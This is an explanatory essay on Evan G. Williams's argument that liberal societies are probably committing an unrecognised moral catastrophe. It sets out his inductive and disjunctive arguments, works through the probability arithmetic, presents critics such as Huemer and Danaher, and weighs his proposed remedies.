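# Philosophers on the possibility of an ongoing moral catastrophe

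## Williams's claim and his argument from past societies

An ongoing moral catastrophe is a grave, large-scale wrong that a society is committing now, usually without recognising it as wrong. In his short article *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe* (2015), the philosopher Evan G. Williams argues that liberal Western societies, and the United States in particular, are probably committing one. He does not say which wrong it is, only that some present policy or institution will turn out to be catastrophically immoral. His first reason is that most other societies have done terrible things with a clear conscience, so ours probably does too. His second is that a society can go badly wrong in so many separate ways that it would be hard to avoid them all.

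Williams counts wrongdoing as catastrophic when it meets three conditions. It must be serious, so if the wrong consists in harming people, the harm must be closer to death or slavery than to insult or inconvenience. It must be large in scale, so a single wrongful execution does not qualify. And many members of the society must share responsibility for it. Williams has in mind Americans who owned no slaves but bought what slaves produced, and Germans who killed nobody but backed the Nazis for economic or patriotic reasons. His argument depends on these three conditions, though Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill defined the term differently in 2025.

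A disaster like slavery was a *material* catastrophe for its victims, who lost their freedom or their lives, and a *moral* catastrophe for the society that carried it out. Members of that society lost what Williams is tempted to call their souls but settles for calling their "moral admirability". Throughout, he fears being on the perpetrators' side without knowing it. In a footnote, he mentions inheriting a handbell that, according to an attached note, was used to call slaves to meals before the Civil War. He wonders what else he may have inherited from the same source.

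### What Williams takes for granted

Williams writes for fellow moral realists, who hold that some moral claims are true whatever any person or society believes. For a realist, slavery was wrong in ancient Athens even if every Athenian approved of it. Realists can still be deeply unsure what the moral truths are. Philosophers call this moral uncertainty, to distinguish it from uncertainty about the facts. Someone may know exactly how a farm raises and slaughters its pigs and still not know whether the slaughter is wrong. Philosophers express this uncertainty in credences, which are degrees of belief written as probabilities. Someone with a credence of 0.1 that the slaughter is wrong thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that it is. Williams wants his readers to have a high credence that their own society is doing something terrible.

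A moral relativist can reject Williams's claim, because if morality consists only of what individuals or societies believe, a society that lives up to its own beliefs does nothing wrong. Williams also considers a subtler objection, which he finds in Michael Zimmerman's work. On this view there are objective moral facts, but people are never morally at fault for missing an obligation that they could not have discovered from the information available to them.

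He answers both with the example of a sincere Nazi. Suppose some Nazis believed, without cynicism or wilful blindness, that they were improving the human condition. Their sincerity might reduce the punishment they deserved, but Williams thinks it could not change the fact that their lives were "morally speaking, spectacularly unsuccessful". He also thinks it matters little whether the underlying mistake was moral or factual. If one anti-Semite thinks genocide is a just punishment for rejecting Jesus, and another thinks all Jews belong to a conspiracy against civilisation, Williams judges neither to be particularly guiltier than the other.

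This is an appeal to intuition, and it will not persuade a relativist who lacks the intuition. It works better against Zimmerman's view, though it also exposes a weakness in Williams's definition. Rosen (1999), in *Responsibility and Moral Ignorance*, separates the claim that an act was wrong from the claim that the agent is to blame for it. His example is a Sumerian lord who buys and sells human beings in a culture where nobody has ever objected to slavery on principle. Rosen says that what the lord does is wrong, but that only a moral genius would have seen this, so we should not hold it against him. Williams's third condition is about responsibility, which he explains in terms of blame. If he means blame strictly, and Rosen is right, then Sumer suffered no moral catastrophe, and neither does any present society whose ignorance is equally innocent. Williams therefore needs to mean something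 weaker, such as having a part in the wrong, and his willingness to call the Nazi's error "an innocent mistake" suggests that he does. A moral catastrophe is then something to dread even for people whom nobody could fairly blame, much as a careful driver who injures a pedestrian feels dreadful about it.

### The inductive argument

Given those assumptions, the argument from past societies, which Williams calls the Inductive Worry, runs as follows:

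1. A society can do grave wrong while its members sincerely believe they are acting well.
2. Nearly every other society has done so.
3. We are in much the same position to judge our own values as they were to judge theirs.
4. So our society is probably doing grave wrong unawares.

Williams supports the second premise mostly with a challenge. He asks for one society, other than his own, that did not oppress people on grounds such as race, gender, religion or parentage, did not launch unnecessary wars or exploit foreigners, and did not routinely sanction torture, and he doubts that there is one. Huemer (2016), in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, better documents how violent and illiberal the past was, though his aim is to show how far humanity has come. He cites estimates that between ten and thirty per cent of all deaths in primitive societies were killings by other people.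 He also notes that medieval capital offences included gossip and stealing cabbages, and that Aristotle saw nothing wrong with making war to capture slaves.

Williams supports the third premise with the example of the Romans, who congratulated themselves on being civilised because, unlike the barbarians, they had abolished human sacrifice. That was real progress, but they still crucified criminals and owned slaves. They could see how much their values had improved but not how much improvement was still to come, and Williams thinks we are in the same position. Some generation may eventually get morality right, but to assume that ours is the one would be "un-Copernican", repeating the old error of putting ourselves at the centre of things.

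Williams also argues that any generation that finally makes no moral mistakes will probably have been raised by one that made very few, whereas his own parents grew up when people took racial segregation for granted. His reasoning is that moral change comes in small steps, and Huemer's history offers some support. John Locke argued for tolerating other religions but could not bring himself to extend toleration to atheists, because that was too far from the norms of his culture. Later reformers, starting from Locke's position, were able to extend it to them.

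However, getting everything right is a far higher standard than avoiding catastrophe. A generation might hold many mistaken moral views, none of which leads to anything on the scale of slavery, and the remark about parents gives no reason to rule that out. The philosopher John Danaher makes the same mistake when he restates the argument in *Are we in the midst of an ongoing moral catastrophe?* (2019), a post on his blog Philosophical Disquisitions. He thinks the argument's weak point is the assumption that the present resembles the past, and he defends that assumption on the ground that it would be arrogant to claim perfect moral knowledge. That would be arrogant, but an opponent of Williams only has to claim that our remaining errors are not enormous.

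A better defence of the third premise explains why people go wrong. In *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, Buchanan and Powell argue that people have often been mistaken about morality and that there is no reason to think the sources of their mistakes have gone. Psychologists still find motivated reasoning, and false beliefs that persist after correction, in normal people. This gives the induction a mechanism, because if we still have the faculties that let decent people live comfortably with slavery, we could make another error as large.

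### Were the wrongdoers really unaware?

According to the second premise, past wrongdoers acted in ignorance. Williams admits that he is no historian and bases this largely on his own impression. His examples are crusaders and inquisitors who tortured and killed in the name of a good God, and men who stone their wives or daughters for the sake of honour. He finds it hard to believe that so many people were only pretending when they talked of justice and honour.

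Wilful ignorance is another possibility besides innocent error and pretence. Michele Moody-Adams has argued that much moral ignorance is "affected", meaning that people choose not to know what they can and should know, like a banker who insists on not hearing how the bank makes its money. Free Greeks lived off slavery, so they had a strong motive not to look into it. In *The Idea of Moral Progress* (1999), Moody-Adams also denies that past societies failed because they lacked new moral ideas. She thinks moral insights could never spread if they required people to adopt totally new concepts.

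Rosen's Sumerian lord is the natural counterexample. Rosen distinguishes him from Thomas Jefferson, who was plainly confronted with the case against slavery. But he also extends the excuse to an American father of 1952 who saves for his sons' education and not his daughters', because everyone the father takes seriously thinks the same way. Benson offers a more telling case in *Culture and Responsibility*, a reply to Moody-Adams. Aristotle had good reasons of self-interest not to examine slavery, but he examined it anyway, recognised possible objections, and concluded that some slavery was natural. Benson suggests that part of the trouble is that oppressive practices hide the evidence against them, since an aristocrat who never worked beside slaves had little chance to see what they were capable of.

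Much of this dispute is about blame. Harman (2011), in *Does Moral Ignorance Exculpate?*, holds that many morally ignorant wrongdoers are blameworthy, and *Vice, Blameworthiness and Cultural Ignorance* traces their blameworthiness to vices that produced the ignorance. Williams can stay neutral about blame, because a slaveholder who has avoided thinking about slavery still does not believe that it is wrong, so affected ignorance is enough for the second premise. But if Moody-Adams is right, our own worst wrongs are probably ones we could recognise fairly easily, without moral genius, if we stopped looking away.

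Evidence that people in past societies knew they were doing wrong would weaken the argument more. MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord restate the induction in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020). *Does Moral Philosophy Drive Moral Progress?* criticizes that passage and raises the worry that humanity "just regularly and knowingly does the wrong thing". Societies that knowingly did wrong are still evidence that our own society does wrong, but they don't support the conclusion's further claim that it does so "unawares".

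### Judging the past by present values

Williams condemns past societies by the moral standards of his own time, then concludes that those standards probably contain serious mistakes. If they do, there is reason to doubt his judgments of the past. Philosophers of science face a similar puzzle with the pessimistic induction, the argument that present theories will probably turn out to be false because so many successful past theories did. Anyone making this argument relies on present theories to show that the past ones were false.

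The circularity is less serious than it looks, because the argument requires little moral knowledge. We only need to know that some practices are gravely wrong. Huemer says that we may not quite know how we ought to act, but we do know that we should not hold slaves, torture suspects into confessing, or attack people to steal their land. Someone can be certain of all this and still suspect that there are other wrongs they have not recognized. Danaher points out that nihilists, and conservatives who prefer the morality of the past, might reject the second premise, but they would have to deny that slavery and genocide were catastrophes.

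Williams needs the short list, and he needs it to be knowledge. Without it, a defender could still argue that past and present values conflict, so either past societies were wrong or we are wrong to condemn them. But in the second case, our error need not be a catastrophe. If slavery were, absurdly, permissible, we would be mistaken to condemn it, but nobody dies or loses their liberty because we refuse to keep slaves. Realism alone does not give Williams the knowledge he needs, because there could be moral truths that nobody can discover.

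Danaher states the conclusion partly in terms of what later generations will criticise us for, and Williams expects that our descendants may well view us with repugnance. These are predictions about opinion, and it is also a mistake to confuse them with claims about whether we are doing wrong. A post on the blog Cold Takes, *"Moral progress" vs. the simple passage of time*, records the common objection that people in the future will judge us harshly just because views change, not because of moral progress. The objection is sound against anyone who treats future disapproval as proof of wrongdoing. Grigoriev (2020), in *History Will Judge*, notes that historians sometimes have crucial information that contemporaries lacked. This would give later judgments some authority, but only where missing information was the problem. A society could also be committing a catastrophe that no later generation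 ever condemns.

### Moral progress

Huemer's history also suggests an objection to Williams, which is that we may no longer be in the Romans' moral position. European murder rates have fallen from about 35 per 100,000 people in 1300 to about 3 today. In 1800 no country was a genuine democracy by modern standards, and about half are now. Slavery is now illegal everywhere.

Huemer concedes that many cultures have wrongly thought themselves special, but he argues that some really are. Ours has modern science, which is why it makes sense to trust its experts on the age of the Earth. Moral progress, he thinks, is slower. In each generation, a few people see slightly past their society's errors. They tend to be more rational and more influential than the defenders of the status quo, so the norms shift, and the next reformers start from the new norms. If he is right, the charge of being "un-Copernican"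 is somewhat weaker, because a working method of correcting errors does make a culture special.

Past moral progress does not show that the large errors are behind us. Huemer expects further progress, and claims only that present practices are reliably better than past ones. A society can be much better than Rome and still be doing something monstrous. The record of progress includes only the errors people noticed, so no trend in it can show how many they have missed. LSE's *Moral Progress* considers the suggestion that we have run out of substantial improvements to make, and observes that the philosophical literature focuses on past cases, such as abolition and universal suffrage, on which nearly everyone now agrees. Huemer also thinks that liberalisation has sped up over the last fifty years. If people are finding errors faster than ever, that is, if anything, a reason to doubt that few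 are left.

Buchanan and Powell offer a more discriminating test, arguing that moral judgment is more reliable where people have good factual information, hear from those who used to be excluded from discussion, and do not live in extreme inequality. They retell Tocqueville's story of a French aristocrat, an affectionate grandmother, who wrote a letter before the Revolution reporting with approval that the authorities had hanged thirteen tax protesters from the village by her family's estate. Modern democracies plainly do better, but much of the improvement comes from letting wronged people object, which will help least when the victims cannot.

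Hopster (2019), in *Explaining historical moral convergence*, argues against Huemer that the worldwide shift towards liberal values is better explained if there are no mind-independent moral truths to discover. If so, Huemer would lose his reason for thinking that moral errors are becoming fewer. This would not help Williams, because his first premise presupposes moral realism.

### How many separate cases?

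Many past societies are not independent evidence, although Williams treats them as if they were. Rome borrowed from Greece, medieval Europe from Rome, and the colonial powers from one another. A practice that spreads by imitation or conquest appears in many societies even if people made the original mistake only once.

Laplace's rule of succession gives a rough idea of how much difference this makes. If all *n* cases observed so far share some feature, and we began with no opinion about how common it is, the chance that the next case shares it is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Thirty independent guilty societies would put the chance that ours is guilty at 31/32, or about 97 per cent. If mutual influence reduces the thirty to the equivalent of three, the chance drops to 4/5. Our society would still probably be guilty, but this assumes that it is one more case of the same kind, which believers in moral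 progress deny. Some cases really were separate, though. The Aztecs kept slaves and sacrificed captives without any contact with Europe or Asia.

The optimists' evidence has to be discounted for the same reason. Huemer charts the abolition of slavery in 49 countries and takes worldwide convergence as a sign that people are discovering the truth, but countries that copied their neighbours or gave in to foreign pressure did not each discover it independently.

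In another respect, influence between societies favours Williams. Our society descends from several of the guilty ones and took over much of their law, religion and property. It also inherited their corrections, but the heirs of a family of societies are likely to share any mistake common to the whole family, and unlikely to notice it. Rome and the antebellum South may therefore be better guides to our own failings than an unrelated society would be.

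## The argument from the number of possible mistakes

Williams's second argument, which does not depend on history, is that a society can go catastrophically wrong in many separate ways. Even if each is unlikely, the chance that at least one has happened is considerably higher than the chance of any particular one. Williams calls this the Disjunctive Worry, after the logical term for a statement of the form "A or B or C", a disjunction.

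Some of Williams's readers will be activists who are already certain that their society is committing a particular atrocity, and they would accept his conclusion without the argument. He therefore asks all readers to imagine that their favourite political causes have triumphed and that society runs exactly as they think best. He argues that a catastrophe would probably be going on even then. This makes his task harder, because he can't rely on any practice the reader already objects to. The risks also differ from reader to reader. An opponent of abortion, for example, imagines a society that forbids it, and has to worry that the ban forces women to bear children for no good reason.

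Williams also limits his list to mistakes that could be seriously victimising about a million people a year, or could be comparably wrong in some other way. A million a year is roughly the rate at which the Nazis killed Jews during the Holocaust. He does not claim that every mistake on the list would be fully as bad as the Holocaust, because the Holocaust was also evil in other ways, for instance as an attempted genocide.

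### Seven kinds of mistake

Williams sorts the possibilities into seven kinds. His figures are mostly for the United States and date from his 2015 paper or a few years earlier.

1. We could be wrong about who has moral standing, meaning whose interests count. Fetuses and farm animals are his main cases.
2. We could be wrong about what harms people. Richard Dawkins, for example, has argued that religious indoctrination can damage children badly enough to count as abuse.
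3. We could be wrong about duties other than avoiding harm. If keeping faith matters as much as not injuring people, then the 800,000 or more American couples who divorce each year, after solemnly promising to stay together, are doing something terrible.
4. We could be wrong about how to weigh one person's claims against another's, as in disputes over affirmative action and taxation.
5. We could be wrong about how to respond to injustice. By Williams's rough calculation, at least one and a half million American prisoners would be free if the country's incarceration rate were as low as that of Britain, Canada or Mexico.
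6. We could be wrong about which bad situations we may ignore. Over a billion people are desperately poor or horribly oppressed, and we could give them much more help.
7. We could be wrong about what we owe to future generations. Our choices might decide whether humanity spreads across the stars or dies out within a few centuries.

There is usually more than one way to make each kind of mistake, as Williams shows for moral standing. If every human organism has the same right to life as an adult, then by allowing abortion the United States had tolerated the equivalent of about a million murders a year for four decades. If moral standing depends on sentience, the capacity to feel, the victims are animals. Americans slaughtered about 100 million pigs a year. Suppose a pig is one hundredth as conscious as a human being, and the wrongness of killing is proportional to the victim's consciousness.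 Then killing those pigs is as wrong as killing a million people, which is exactly his threshold. Even if neither fetuses nor animals matter, about a million women a year became pregnant by accident and raised the child, often at the expense of their education or career, presumably because their culture had taught them that this was right. If that teaching was false, their culture shares responsibility for derailing their plans.

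Some of these examples are weaker than others. Two people who both want a divorce can release each other from their promise, so only some of the 800,000 look like betrayals. A disrupted career is a real loss, but it is hard to see it as close enough to death or slavery to meet Williams's definition. The prisons and the pigs are better examples, because if these practices are wrong at all, the harm is plainly grave.

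Williams also allows that we may be mistaken on an issue nobody has raised yet. He can't give a true example, but a footnote comes close. Most people assume that the corpus callosum, the bundle of nerve fibres joining the two halves of the brain, unites them in a single consciousness. The footnote suggests that it may instead let a dominant mind in one half give orders to a subordinate mind in the other. In the worst case, Williams writes, America contains 300 million human slaves whose boredom and frustration nobody has tried to relieve.

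This is unlikely, though less fanciful than it sounds. In experiments on patients whose corpus callosum has been surgically cut, the two halves of a patient's body can do quite different things. Gottlieb, writing for the research group Rethink Priorities, gives a credence of up to 0.1 to there being more than one subject in these patients. There is less reason to suspect a second subject in an intact brain. Blackmon (2016) argues in *Hemispherectomies and Independently Conscious Brain Regions* that typical human brains host many minds at once if having a mind depends only on the intrinsic physical properties of things like brains. Even if there were a hidden mind, it would have to be capable of suffering for anyone to wrong it in the way Williams fears.

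### The arithmetic

Suppose someone is 95 per cent confident, for each of 15 practices, that it is not catastrophically wrong. Suppose too that the practices are independent, so that learning the truth about one would not change the odds for any other. Their confidence that none of the 15 is catastrophically wrong should then be 0.95^15, or about 46 per cent, which leaves a 54 per cent chance that at least one is. In general, with *n* independent practices and a risk *p* in each, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

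The result is only just above one half, and it would fall below that if the risk in each practice were under about 4.5 per cent. But Williams thinks his figures are very conservative, because a full list would have far more than 15 items, some would carry a risk well above 5 per cent, and many of the possible errors exclude one another. The table shows how much such assumptions matter. Only the first row is Williams's, and the others are illustrations.

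| Assumption about the 15 practices | Chance of at least one catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 5% risk in each, independent | 53.7% |
| 1% risk in each, independent | 14% |
| 5% risk in each, every error excludes all the others | 75% |
| 5% risk in each, seven opposed pairs and one left over | 54.6% |
| 50% chance that a common reason makes all 15 safe, otherwise 10% risk in each | 40% |
| 5% risk in each, all stand or fall together | 5% |

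The chance of at least one error is higher if the errors exclude one another. Fifteen risks of 5 per cent add up to 75 per cent if no two errors can occur together, but the total is lower if the risks are independent, because several errors might occur at once. Williams's example of exclusion, however, involves only two errors. We may be punishing criminals more harshly than they deserve, or more leniently than their victims deserve, and either error could coexist with a catastrophe in how we treat farm animals. If the fifteen errors form seven such pairs with one left over, the chance of avoiding all of them is 0.9^7 × 0.95, and the total is less than one percentage point higher than if all fifteen were independent. Mutual exclusion therefore adds very little to Williams's case for calling the figures conservative, although opposed errors do make it harder to hedge.

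The length of the list matters more. Danaher, on Philosophical Disquisitions, considers the reply that each risk is far below 5 per cent, and answers that with enough possible errors the total risk will still be high. That is true, but the list has to grow as fast as the risks shrink. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one mistake passes one half at 69 practices when each risk is 1 per cent, and at 693 when each is a tenth of a per cent.

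Describing the same mistake several times does not lengthen the list either. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog, in a post that borrows Williams's title, names twelve candidates and suggests that even a 90 per cent chance of avoiding each would leave poor odds of avoiding them all. If the twelve were independent, the chance of avoiding them all would be 28 per cent. But some are related. His list has separate entries for factory farming and animal slaughter, and for abortion and the natural death of fetuses in large numbers. If fetuses have no moral standing, both of the last two are harmless.

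### Is there only one way out?

Williams says that one can escape this reasoning only by finding "some systematic reason why moral catastrophes are impossible", such as the falsity of moral realism. That claim is too strong, because the table shows that a reader who puts each risk at 1 per cent arrives at an overall risk of 14 per cent without holding that anything is impossible.

A systematic reason also need not be certain to make a difference. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a free, democratic society never wrongs people on this scale and that only people count morally. If so, all 15 practices are safe; otherwise, each carries a 10 per cent risk. Each practice still has a 5 per cent chance of being catastrophic, as Williams supposed, but the chance that at least one is catastrophic falls to 40 per cent. How far it falls depends on how much credence one gives the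 reason. Error theory, the view that all moral claims are false, would rule out every catastrophe at once. In PhilPeople's *Survey Results*, from a 2020 survey of 1,785 philosophers, about 5 per cent accepted it or leaned towards it. For a reader who gave it that much credence and otherwise kept to Williams's figures, the total would fall only from 54 per cent to 51.

If the practices were either all wrong or all acceptable, the total risk would be no higher than the risk in one of them. That is hard to believe of abortion, prisons and world poverty, which raise different questions. The same survey gives some indirect evidence against it. In *Philosophers on Philosophy*, Bourget and Chalmers (2023) looked for underlying outlooks that would explain philosophers' answers to a hundred questions. They found some strong correlations but no large clusters of closely related views, and the most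 powerful single factor accounted for 12.3 per cent of the variation. In their diagram of related answers, abortion sits beside belief in God, while eating meat sits beside a human-centred view of the environment. Patterns of opinion among philosophers may not match dependence among moral truths, and Bourget and Chalmers warn that their results depend heavily on which questions they asked. Still, if these issues all depended on one question, we would expect people who agreed about one issue to agree about the rest.

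Dependence between the risks is also less comforting than it appears from the last row of the table. Fifteen risks of 5 per cent each give an expected 0.75 catastrophes, whether the errors are independent, mutually exclusive or perfectly correlated. If they are perfectly correlated, our society has a 5 per cent chance of being guilty of all fifteen and a 95 per cent chance of being guilty of none.

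### The author who expects mistakes

A reader who accepts Williams's figures is in the odd position of approving of every practice on the list while thinking that one of them is probably monstrous. *The Paradox of the Preface* (Makinson 1965) describes a similar position. An author believes every statement in a new book, but readers found errors in the earlier ones, so the author says in the preface that this book must contain some too. Both attitudes seem reasonable, yet the statements and the preface cannot all be true. Makinson tentatively concludes that each belief is rational by itself but the collection is not. He adds that a philosopher who expects some of his own present views to prove incorrect is "simply being sensible and honest".

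Thinking in credences removes most of the difficulty. Someone can consistently be 95 per cent sure of each of 15 claims and only 46 per cent sure that all of them are true. Williams can therefore answer the tempting objection that nothing is wrong because each practice, examined one at a time, seems acceptable.

The comparison helps Williams less in other ways. A few misprints are enough to make the preface true, but Williams needs an error with a million victims a year. And Makinson's author expects mistakes because earlier books contained them, not because he has multiplied small risks. That is an argument from past cases, like Williams's first argument.

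### Where could the 5 per cent come from?

Williams offers his 5 per cent as an example and does not derive it. Disagreement among people who have studied the questions might suggest a better figure. According to PhilPeople, 13.1 per cent of philosophers lean towards thinking first-trimester abortion impermissible, and Bourget and Chalmers report that 44.9 per cent lean towards vegetarianism or veganism. If those shares were independent probabilities of catastrophe, the chance that at least one of these two practices is a catastrophe would be 52 per cent.

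Nearly half of the philosophers surveyed lean towards the view that eating meat is impermissible. An act can be impermissible without being anything like murder, though, and the respondents were not a random sample of the profession. Williams asks readers to imagine their own ideal society, and a committed vegetarian would imagine one without slaughterhouses. But a meat-eater who learns of the survey result will find it hard to stay 99 per cent sure that eating meat is harmless.

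A commenter on the GreaterWrong copy of Bentham's Bulldog's post thinks the procedure is a trick. People are bad at estimating small probabilities, the commenter argues, so combining a dozen of their estimates will produce a large total whatever the truth. The commenter adds that the separate probabilities should not sum to more than the total probability of evil. That is true only if the errors are mutually exclusive. Fifteen independent risks of 5 per cent sum to 75 per cent, but the chance that at least one occurs is 54 per cent. The point about estimation is sounder. Tversky and Koehler's *Support Theory* (1994) reports experiments in which people judged a possibility more probable once its components were spelled out, though the effect can reverse when the components are atypical.

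This shows that people's judgments are inconsistent, but not which ones to correct. Perhaps listing the possible mistakes makes people overestimate the total probability, or perhaps people overlook most of the ways a society can go wrong until they see them listed. Danaher compares moral catastrophe to death, where any one cause may be unlikely even though dying of something is not. But we know that everyone dies before we estimate how often people die of heart attacks, whereas the total probability of a moral catastrophe is in dispute.

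The list of possible mistakes adds something to the inductive argument where there is a specific argument against a practice. The case against killing pigs, for example, rests on what pigs are like, so it would need an answer even if no earlier society had ever done anything wrong. Someone who believes that moral progress has put us in a better position than the Romans still has to say what is mistaken in that case. If we instead worked out the risk in each practice from the inductive argument, which could supply a total or a general rate at which confident societies turn out to be wrong, the list would only repeat what history had already taught. There are no specific arguments about errors that nobody has thought of, and the main reason to expect such errors is that earlier societies had blind spots too.

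## Williams's remedies and Danaher's objection

Anyone who accepts Williams's arguments believes that their society is probably doing something terrible, but doesn't know what it is or who suffers from it. They therefore can't take the obvious steps of stopping it and compensating the victims. In the second half of his article, Williams takes the catastrophe as given and asks what to do about it.

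People often hedge against moral risk by acting to limit the wrong they would do if a view they doubt turned out to be true. Someone who is unsure whether animals matter morally can become a vegan. Williams thinks this makes sense whether the doubt is about how much pigs feel or about how much a being must feel to matter morally.

He gives three reasons why a society can't protect itself in this way against every mistake on his list. Some of the possible mistakes are opposites. The United States may be fighting too many foreign wars and killing people without justification, or too few and abandoning people to tyrants. Hedges also draw on the same limited resources, since money spent on conserving the environment can't be spent on feeding the starving. Finally, a society can't hedge against a wrong that nobody has thought of.

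So hedging is incomplete, but it still works in some cases. Matheson (2021), in *Applying Moral Caution in the Face of Disagreement*, proposes a principle that helps identify them. A person should not do something if they ought at least to suspend judgment about whether it is seriously wrong, and they know that refraining is not wrong. For many people who have looked at the arguments, eating meat meets both conditions. It meets the second because hardly anyone thinks it is wrong to eat a vegetarian dinner. Going to war often fails the second condition, because staying out might be wrong too.

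Doing as little as possible would not keep a society safe from moral catastrophe. Williams imagines people who do only what they need to survive, avoid anything with lasting effects, and perhaps even let humanity die out. They would be less likely to commit anything like murder or slavery, but they would help nobody, and some of the possible catastrophes are failures to help. They would also learn nothing, so their children would be just as ignorant as they were.

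### Learning faster

To end any moral catastrophe, people must first recognise it and then be able to change. Williams argues that a society can prepare for both steps now, and so hedge against moral catastrophe in general.

Williams's first remedy is faster intellectual progress. Suppose it is always wrong to kill self-aware beings unnecessarily. To stop killing dolphins, people who know this must also discover that dolphins are self-aware, that certain nets kill them, and how to feed everyone without those nets. Williams therefore counts most science, some engineering and a good deal of art and literature as part of the intellectual progress needed. He insists on moral progress as well, because technical knowledge without it can be disastrous, and he gives the example of Genghis Khan with nuclear missiles.

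The knowledge also has to reach the right people. A philosopher may know the moral principle, a biologist may know about dolphins, and an engineer may know how to make a safer net, but dolphins will keep dying until the three talk to one another and persuade either the fishermen or a legislature that can regulate fishing. Williams wants a "marketplace of ideas" in which true and useful ideas spread and displace bad ones. He fears we lack one, because many laypeople and legislators still reject evolution and human-caused climate change, or believe that vaccines cause autism.

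Those examples all come from science, where experts can usually point to experiments that show which theory is better, and the difficulty is convincing everyone else. Williams admits that in ethics even the experts have not reached a consensus. His remedy depends on the marketplace favouring true moral ideas over merely attractive ones, but he does not explain how it would do so.

He is willing to pay a great deal for progress. It was worth fighting wars to end slavery and the Holocaust, he says, so ending a hidden wrong on the same scale would also justify "war-scale sacrifice". If there were reason to think they would work, he would consider four measures:

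- People could live more austerely, to free money for science and education.
- They could give up some privacy, so that researchers could collect more social and psychological data.
- Medicine could concentrate on keeping people productive, and do less to prolong the lives or relieve the suffering of the old and dying.
- Schools could concentrate on the most talented children.

Williams recommends these measures because of the unknown victims, and would not recommend any of them for the known benefits of progress alone. If a catastrophe wrongs a million people a year, a reform with a one per cent chance of ending it a year sooner would spare 10,000 of them on average. He compares people who are unwilling to make these sacrifices to Southerners before the Civil War, who were right that abolition would damage their economy but wrong to think that this could outweigh ending slavery.

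But the abolitionists knew which wrong they were fighting and what would end it. Williams's measures might achieve nothing, and their harms are more certain than their benefits. More than two and a half million Americans die each year. If less relief for the dying left even half of them in serious pain, the policy would harm over a million people a year, which is the scale Williams uses for a moral catastrophe.

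### Keeping the ability to change

Williams's second remedy is a more flexible society, since recognising a wrong does little good if people can't afford to stop it. If Americans decided to give up animal farming, half a million workers in meat processing would need new jobs, and farmers would have to replace feed crops with vegetables. Only a society with spare resources could pay for these changes, and it might also owe compensation to victims. Williams therefore wants countries to avoid large debts and to save for moral emergencies, as they stockpile supplies for military ones.

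Saving has a moral drawback that he does not discuss. His own list includes doing too little for the world's poorest people, and money set aside for an unidentified wrong is not available to help them.

Williams thinks designers of everything from cities to household appliances should give more weight to how easily people could alter their designs later, because even rich societies can build things that are hard to change. Many American towns, for example, have no pavements, and their streets end in cul-de-sacs that no bus could serve efficiently. If people found that they had to give up private cars, they would have to rebuild these towns almost completely.

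Laws, like concrete structures, can be hard to change. In 1861, as Southern states were seceding, Congress passed the Corwin Amendment to the US Constitution. If enough states had ratified it, the federal government would have had no power to abolish slavery, and no later amendment could have given it that power. Congress hoped to prevent a civil war, but Williams thinks the amendment conceded too much. He thinks even supporters of slavery should have seen this, because they might have been wrong about slavery and the amendment would have left the country no way to correct the mistake.

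He also criticises the Eighteenth Amendment, which put Prohibition in the Constitution when Congress could have proposed an amendment that only gave it the power to regulate alcohol. Later majorities, who would know from experience how Prohibition worked, therefore could not end it by ordinary law. Williams prefers sunset clauses, under which a policy lapses unless people who have lived with it choose to renew it.

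### Danaher's objection

Writing on Philosophical Disquisitions, Danaher agrees that Williams has found a real problem but thinks both remedies are too vague to be worthwhile. He also poses a dilemma for Williams about how far our moral uncertainty extends.

If our uncertainty extends to everything, Williams's remedies are as risky as anything else we might do. People may be biased towards certain moral errors, and a freer market in ideas could then spread those errors faster. Censorship is dangerous too, because it often blocks reforms that a society needs. We would have to find exactly the right balance between openness and censorship, with no reliable way to do so. Flexibility is also risky, because moral revolutionaries have often seized power and led their societies to ruin. Danaher suggests that people wrote values into constitutions partly to guard against this. He concludes that uncertainty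 on this scale is "paralysing".

But if some moral beliefs are secure, Danaher thinks we should hold on to them and use them to judge and limit every reform. He expects the result to be much more conservative than Williams's proposals. His own candidate for such a belief is negative utilitarianism, which he describes as the view that it is better to minimise suffering than to maximise pleasure or joy. He finds it plausible, and easier to follow than the opposite view, because we can be more confident about what causes suffering than about what brings joy. He doubts that it would support Williams's reforms.

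Williams is not committed to the unlimited uncertainty in the first half of the dilemma. His arithmetic starts from a reader who is 95 per cent sure about each practice, and his argument from history depends on our knowing that slavery was wrong. Even deep uncertainty would not make every option equally risky. Doing nothing is also a choice, so the question is whether a society that examines its practices is more likely to find its errors than one that does not. The bias Danaher points out is still a serious problem for the marketplace of ideas. American abolitionists argued against slavery for decades without persuading most slaveholders.

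The second half of the dilemma is the stronger objection, though it need not lead to conservative conclusions. Secure moral beliefs would limit the means a society could use, and would probably forbid leaving the dying in pain for the sake of progress. But they could also require enormous changes. A society that really tried to minimise suffering would probably start with its factory farms and send far more help to the world's poor.

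Danaher's principle also settles some questions that Williams wants to keep open. Killing a pig painlessly, or aborting a fetus too young to feel anything, causes the victim no suffering, so on this principle neither act would wrong the victim. If minimising suffering were all that mattered, the painless extinction of humanity would be a good outcome, but Williams rejects that option.

Williams anticipates part of the objection. He concedes that if we sacrificed enough freedom and happiness for progress, those measures might themselves "turn out to be among those needing future reversal", but he thinks they may still be justified for a time, in order to end other catastrophes. He gives the analogy of a man who is sinking into mental illness and foresees that he will murder someone unless he gets help. Most people would agree that the man ought to see a psychiatrist now instead of going shopping,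 although shopping is innocent in itself. But this man knows what he is going to do and what would prevent it, and he only has to give up a shopping trip. People in Williams's society don't know what wrong they are committing or what would prevent it, and some of those who would bear the sacrifices are dying patients.

Reversing a policy also won't undo some of these harms. A country that abandons austerity can't relieve the pain of people who have already died. A government that has gathered intimate data on its citizens may use the data to stay in power, and Williams lists despotism among the things that prevent reform. By his own standard of flexibility, he should reject some of the sacrifices he is willing to consider.

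### Rules that are hard to change

If the states had ratified the Corwin Amendment in 1861, it would have become the Thirteenth Amendment. The Thirteenth Amendment they did ratify, in 1865, abolished slavery. It has the feature Williams dislikes in Prohibition, a direct ban that later majorities can't lift by ordinary law. If Congress had added a twenty-year sunset clause, as Williams advises, abolition would have come up for renewal in 1885, when former Confederates were back in Congress. Danaher is plainly right here that a rigid rule can protect people.

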